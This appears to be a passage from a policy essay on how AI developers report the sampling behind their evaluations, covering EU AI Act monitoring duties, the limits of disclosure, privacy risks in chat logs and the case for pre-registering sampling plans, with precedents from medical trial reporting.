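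The Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative", but Article 72 does not require this of monitoring data. A provider could therefore test its system on a well-balanced dataset before release and then rely on complaints and reports from its most cooperative customers to monitor it. Regulators could object that this is not systematic, but the Act does not require a random sample, a response rate or a count of exclusions.

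Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had separate duties, including reporting serious incidents. These reports cover only flagged cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes closer to addressing selection. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that test results should hold in real conditions. Drawing a random sample of conversations is only one of many ways a developer could argue that its evaluations meet this requirement.

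### The limits of disclosure

A full account of a biased sample does not correct the bias. In the visit-preparation trial, readers know that 771 of the 866 analysed conversations have no 14-day survey, but not what those people would have answered. Disclosure is more useful when it includes enough detail for readers to do their own calculations. The Copilot pilot at the Department for Business and Trade published its blank answers and its split between volunteers and random recipients, so outsiders can work out how much each might affect the results.

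Some details can also identify people. If a company reports that 39 of 40 people in a team were satisfied in March and 39 of 39 in April, after one person left, that person's former colleagues can guess who was unhappy. Chat logs carry a greater risk. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and descriptions of activity could help someone identify an unnamed user. AAPOR now tells researchers to consider what readily available AI tools could reveal before they release data. Developers can usually protect users by merging small groups and giving counts instead of examples. The risk of identifying someone is a poor reason to withhold the total number of conversations.

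Companies also have less sympathetic reasons for not reporting how people and conversations were selected. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A company that publishes a low response rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes none, even if the competitor's rate was lower. This is the best argument for making the list compulsory, since companies that disclose their rates would no longer be compared with companies that don't.

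Readers may ignore details about selection even when they are reported. In a 2017 study of how Americans judge opinion polls, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott found that people considered a poll more credible when its result agreed with their own view. An appendix is unlikely to change this, so developers can at least put the most important limit in the same sentence as the figure, for example "90% of the 2% of conversations that users rated".

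Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting standards improve reports somewhat. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT reporting guidelines, covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed the guidelines had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Few evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and careful journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT. The AI guidance is too recent for a similar test.

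### Registering the sampling plan

Researchers can make disclosure more trustworthy by publishing their plan before they see any results. Otherwise, readers have to trust that the developer chose the population, exclusions and stopping rule in advance. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful. A random batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the developer reviews up to five such batches and publishes the first clean one, the chance that it can report "no harmful conversations in 100" rises to 90%. If the developer had registered a plan to review a single batch, readers could tell that it had departed from the plan, provided that someone could check how many batches it had reviewed.

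For a harm rate, the plan should specify the period, the sampling frame, the number of conversations to draw, the permitted reasons for exclusion, the version of the grader, the subgroups to report and when the review will end. The developer can deposit the plan with an outside registry that records the date. If early publication would help someone game the evaluation, the registry can keep the plan sealed until the results come out.

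The strongest evidence for registration again comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration probably explains some of this fall, because it stopped researchers from choosing a flattering outcome afterwards. But the treatments also changed, and it is harder to improve on existing care when that care is already good.

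Registration works only if somebody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. Researchers had dropped outcomes they had promised to report and added others without saying so. An AI developer could also depart from a registered sampling plan without saying so, which is a reason to have an outside evaluator check the report against the plan.

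A plan shouldn't prevent researchers from changing their minds for good reasons. OpenAI's researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 and disclosed the dates of both, so readers can judge the revision. Registration also shouldn't stop a developer from investigating an unexpected harm, as long as it reports the finding as unplanned and then uses a fresh random sample to estimate how often the harm occurs.
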